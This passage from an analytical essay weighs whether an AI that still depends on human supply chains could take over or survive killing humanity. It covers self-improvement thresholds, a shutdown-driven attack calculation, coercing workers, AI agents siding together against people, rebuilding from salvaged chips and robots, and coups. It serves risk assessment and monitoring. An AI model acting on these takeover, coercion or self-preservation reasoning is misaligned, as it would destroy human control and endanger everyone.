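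Time could also be a bottleneck. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. At three months each, four rounds fit in a year. If those rounds made a model 2, 3, 4 and then 5 times better, it would end the year 120 times better, which is faster than exponential growth but still finite. An AI could shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

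### A feedback loop that is not yet strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in computing power, human labour or other outside inputs. This "self-sustaining acceleration", as they call it, requires much less independence than Cotra's self-sufficiency, because people would still run the power stations and replace broken machines.

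Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

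One estimate of how close AI has come compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Clearing the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures people's own tasks, which are only part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point has probably been growing. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and AI might already have passed it. The three sets of estimates are also not fully independent, because Whitfill worked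 on all of them.

An experiment by METR suggests otherwise. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. An AI could therefore progress quickly until it uses up the easy improvements, then stall.

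Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the 15% calculation, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold, and that existing tests measure parts of the loop but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development. The companies could provide some of this evidence by publishing how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

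Crossing the threshold might also produce an AI with uneven skills. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow skills that improve algorithms could accelerate without the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, unlike repairs to a power station. An AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research without getting much closer to running its own supply chain.

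Revenue could strengthen the loop, because a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips for experiments and training. But the shortages of memory and packaging would still limit the supply of those chips.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky compares losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that the AI would lose too, because killing the people who run its supply chain would destroy the system that keeps it running. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra agrees that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would not survive either.

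This argument assumes that the AI cares about surviving or has a goal that requires it to survive. AI Impacts points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power. But such an AI could still cause mass deaths by accident or because a person told it to.

An AI with long-term goals might also attack while it still depended on people if it expected to be shut down. Suppose it thought it had a 10% chance of surviving without them. Attacking would be a terrible choice if it was otherwise likely to keep running, but a good one if it had only a 5% chance of being left running. Dependence on people therefore gives an AI a strong reason to wait, but that reason weakens if it expects to be shut down anyway.

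People also worry about outcomes other than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future. An AI that depends on human workers would lose its supplies in a collapse, much as it would if humans went extinct, but not under disempowerment, because the workers would still be there.

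### Ruling people it still needs

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs would not need to be smarter than people to overpower them. It estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level intellectual skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The estimate assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036 and takes much less computing power to run than to train. The copies could earn money, hire people, win allies or make threats while running on hardware that people built and maintained.

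AI Impacts considers this reply but doubts that an AI could persuade everyone it needed. The relevant engineers are scattered across many countries and have different loyalties, so persuading them would be much harder than persuading a small group.

But rulers have seldom had to persuade each worker. Stalin couldn't have run a railway or a steelworks by himself, but he controlled the people who could. Most employees keep working under a new owner or government because they need the pay or fear the consequences of refusing. Chip engineers could stop an AI by walking out together, but one who walked out alone would mostly harm himself. Even suppliers that a customer can't replace have little leverage over it if they can't act together.

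Stalin's example also shows why this could be slow. He spent years building alliances inside a party that already held power. An AI would start without an office, an army or a legal right to own anything, and its opponents could switch off its computers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) stresses that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI agents might resist. Cold Takes replies that the other agents wouldn't help if they sided with one another against people. Nobody knows whether they would, and this probably matters more than anything about factories to whether a dependent AI could take over.

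People and AI can also depend on each other. If hospitals, banks and power grids relied on AI, switching it off would hurt the people who did it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually hand over decisions until they had no realistic way to take them back. The AI might then need people just as much as before, but they would seriously harm themselves by withdrawing their support.

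### Whether a few surviving machines could rebuild

Some people who expect an AI takeover think an AI could survive wiping out humanity even if it had no industry of its own. They imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI as capable as a brilliant human, running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and each set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts. The AIs then have as long as they need to learn how to make chips.

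The usual objection is that electricity grids would fail within days or weeks of losing their operators. This is a serious problem for an AI in a large data centre, but not for an AI that already has its own solar power. Panels can last about thirty years. However, an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor draws up to 700 watts, and a 400-watt panel might average 80 watts over day and night, so each processor would need about nine panels as well as batteries. It is also far from certain that an AI this capable would fit on one chip.

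Worn-out chips would be less of an obstacle if the survivors kept most of their processors switched off as spares. A million processors, run a thousand at a time for six years each, would last 6,000 years if the spares didn't deteriorate. Deterioration would shorten that, but even a small fraction of 6,000 years is longer than the decades Lee thinks people would need to restart the chip industry. Rebuilding would be slower, though, because a thousand processors have much less computing power than a million.

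The robots are the weakest part of the story. Their numbers can grow only if

working life of a robot ÷ working time to build its replacement > 1.

Figure's earlier robot worked for about 1,250 hours at BMW. If a robot lasted that long and needed 2,000 hours to find the parts for another and assemble it, two robots would build an average of 1.25 replacements before wearing out, and their number would keep falling. To increase their number, they would have to build a replacement in less than 1,250 hours or repair one another well enough to last longer. Current robots almost certainly couldn't do this. A robot as dexterous as a good mechanic might do it easily, since cars, tools and spare parts would be everywhere.

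The survivors could also aim for a simpler chip industry than today's. Electron beams can draw very fine circuits without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but they work far too slowly for ordinary commercial production. Survivors with no competitors could accept this inefficiency and build many electron-beam machines. They would still need pure silicon, vacuum equipment and many chemicals.

So an AI that already has capable robots and its own power supply wouldn't necessarily destroy itself by causing human extinction, even if it can't yet make a chip. But its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. If it could keep its position while it waited, it would do better to let people build the robots and automate the factories first.

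### Which threats depend on self-sufficiency

The table covers an AI that has no nanofactory and still needs people to run its supply chain.

| Scenario | Effect of the AI's dependence |
|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone at once and continues without them | Fails, unless a few machines can rebuild |
| An AI takes control and kills people once it can replace them | Delays the killing but not necessarily the takeover |
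| One project outgrows the rest of the world's industry | Delayed until it can replace or control its suppliers |
| An AI that doesn't value its own survival causes mass deaths | Untouched |
| A small group of people uses AI to seize a government | Untouched |
| People gradually lose control over important decisions | Untouched |

The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book belongs in the second row. As Kraus summarises it, the AI starts a plague that lasts for years and only later invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. In between, it has to run on ordinary hardware. If those factories proved impossible, the AI would have to wait for ordinary robots, and people would have longer to find out what it was doing and stop it.

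A coup is the clearest case where self-sufficiency is irrelevant, because the people who seize power can keep everyone else working. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises research on how a very small group, or even one person, might seize power. Leaders now need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check long before it could replace miners or chip engineers.

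Any delay that dependence causes is useful only if somebody notices what is happening. Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for them. Those steps would be much harder to recognise if companies were already automating their factories as fast as they could.
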